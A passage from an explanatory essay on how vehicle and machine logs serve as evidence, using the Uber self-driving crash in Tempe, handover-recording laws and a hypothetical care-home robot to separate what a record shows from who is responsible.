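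Much of the evidence came from Uber, so the NTSB compared it with data from Volvo, which had built the car. The two sets matched on how the car had moved. But Volvo's recorders held only 8 to 15 seconds of data, and the NTSB could not use them to confirm how Uber's software had interpreted what it detected.

Uber's data showed serious faults in its own system. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Evidence that hurts the company supplying it is easier to trust, since a company altering the data would have had little reason to leave it in.

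Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, so the disputed records never went before a trial jury. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Recorders that show who was in control

When a person and a machine share the driving, people may dispute which one was in control at the time of a crash. Some laws require a recorder to settle this. Section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act requires cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the time and their position when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system prompts the driver to take over, and when the system has a technical fault. UN Regulation 157, an international standard for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a data store that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over,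 or starts an emergency manoeuvre.

Such a record can expose a simple lie. A driver who says that the car was steering itself will have trouble explaining a log showing that he switched the system off ten minutes earlier. The record can also protect a driver from a manufacturer who blames human error for something the software did.

A record of who was in control at the moment of impact would have been misleading in Tempe. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and this switched the automation off. At 39 mph, the car travelled about one foot in that time. The record would correctly show that a human was in control at impact, although the software had been driving for the previous 19 minutes.

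An investigator also needs to know how much warning the driver had. Uber's system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before reacting, because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve. The alert therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. If a recorder stored times only to the nearest second, the alert, the handover and the collision could all have the same time stamp, and nobody could tell whether the driver had time to respond.

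Even precise times wouldn't settle whether she should have acted sooner. The alert came too late to be useful, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for one. The NTSB found that she had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It based that finding on the cameras and the tests at the site, since a switch record doesn't cover what the driver could see.

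A log of warnings has a similar limit. In *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?*, Gless, Lederer and Weigend imagine a BMW testifying that it sounded a collision alert and that its driver "ignored the warning". A log could confirm that the alert sounded, but not that the driver heard it and chose to continue.

Suppose the robot in the care home had asked the carer to take over through her tablet and logged "staff control" at 02:14:08.3. The bumper touched the bed at 02:14:08.4. The log would show that the carer was in control during the collision, but a tenth of a second isn't long enough for anyone to stop a robot.

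### Showing what happened and deciding who is responsible

A machine's record mainly bears on whether its operator did something, which is a different question from whether the operator is responsible. Uber could truthfully say that its system had worked as designed on the night of the crash, since the car reported no sensor or system failures. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and lacking measures against inattention.

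Uber made several of its decisions long before the crash. One was to switch off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. The companies' reason was that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, but the figures suggest that Uber had removed a useful protection.

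In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car. After that, the camera facing the driver was one of the few ways to find out whether a driver was paying attention, but Uber rarely checked the video. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers who had broken its rule against using phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that it had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.

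According to Phoenix New Times, Vasquez's lawyers went further and argued that Uber had intentionally risked the safety of the public and its backup drivers to stay competitive. The NTSB findings support the complaint about poor supervision, but not the claim that Uber took that risk intentionally. They also don't excuse Vasquez or automatically reduce her share of the responsibility, because more than one person or company can be responsible for the same death.

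Polk concluded in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, eight months before the accident investigators adopted their report. That conclusion is compatible with the report's, because a company can contribute to an accident without committing a crime. The investigators don't assign fault or blame, and federal law prohibits using their report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident.

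A clean log could likewise clear the carer without clearing the care home. The manager might have left the carer alone with forty residents, or told staff to send tea to anyone who rang, including people who could not hold a cup. The robot might have bumped into beds on three earlier nights, and the home might have kept using it. Evidence of all this would be in staff rotas, messages and earlier logs, which an investigator who asked only for that night's log would not see. In the Horizon cases, similarly, the important evidence was in the fault reports.

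### How much a defendant needs to show

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a fairly weak record can be enough for an acquittal. Suppose the other evidence made an override 90% likely, and the diary misses 30% of overrides. The clean diary would reduce the chance of an override to 73%. Courts don't convict by formula, but a juror who thought there was more than a one in four chance that the carer hadn't given the override should not convict her of giving it.

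If the resident sued her, the court would usually ask only whether the claim was more likely true than not. On the same evidence, a 73% probability would be enough to find that she had given the override. The diary could help her avoid a criminal conviction without showing that she was innocent, and her employer might still dismiss her.

A record that raises doubt about one person's guilt isn't enough to convict somebody else. If the diary made it less likely that the carer had changed the speed, suspicion might fall on her colleague on the evening shift, but prosecutors would still need evidence that the colleague had done it.

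Records can also matter before a trial. In 2019 a driver in Arizona hit and killed a police officer who had stopped another car. The state's Department of Public Safety said the driver had confessed to texting just before the crash. His lawyer said the phone's screen had been dark for the 118 seconds before the crash, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Scottsdale man accused of texting in fatal crash with Salt River officer*. A judge found that prosecutors had violated the driver's procedural rights and sent the case back to a grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone. If the phone's record was correct, it contradicted an important part of the accusation, but it couldn't show that he was watching the road.
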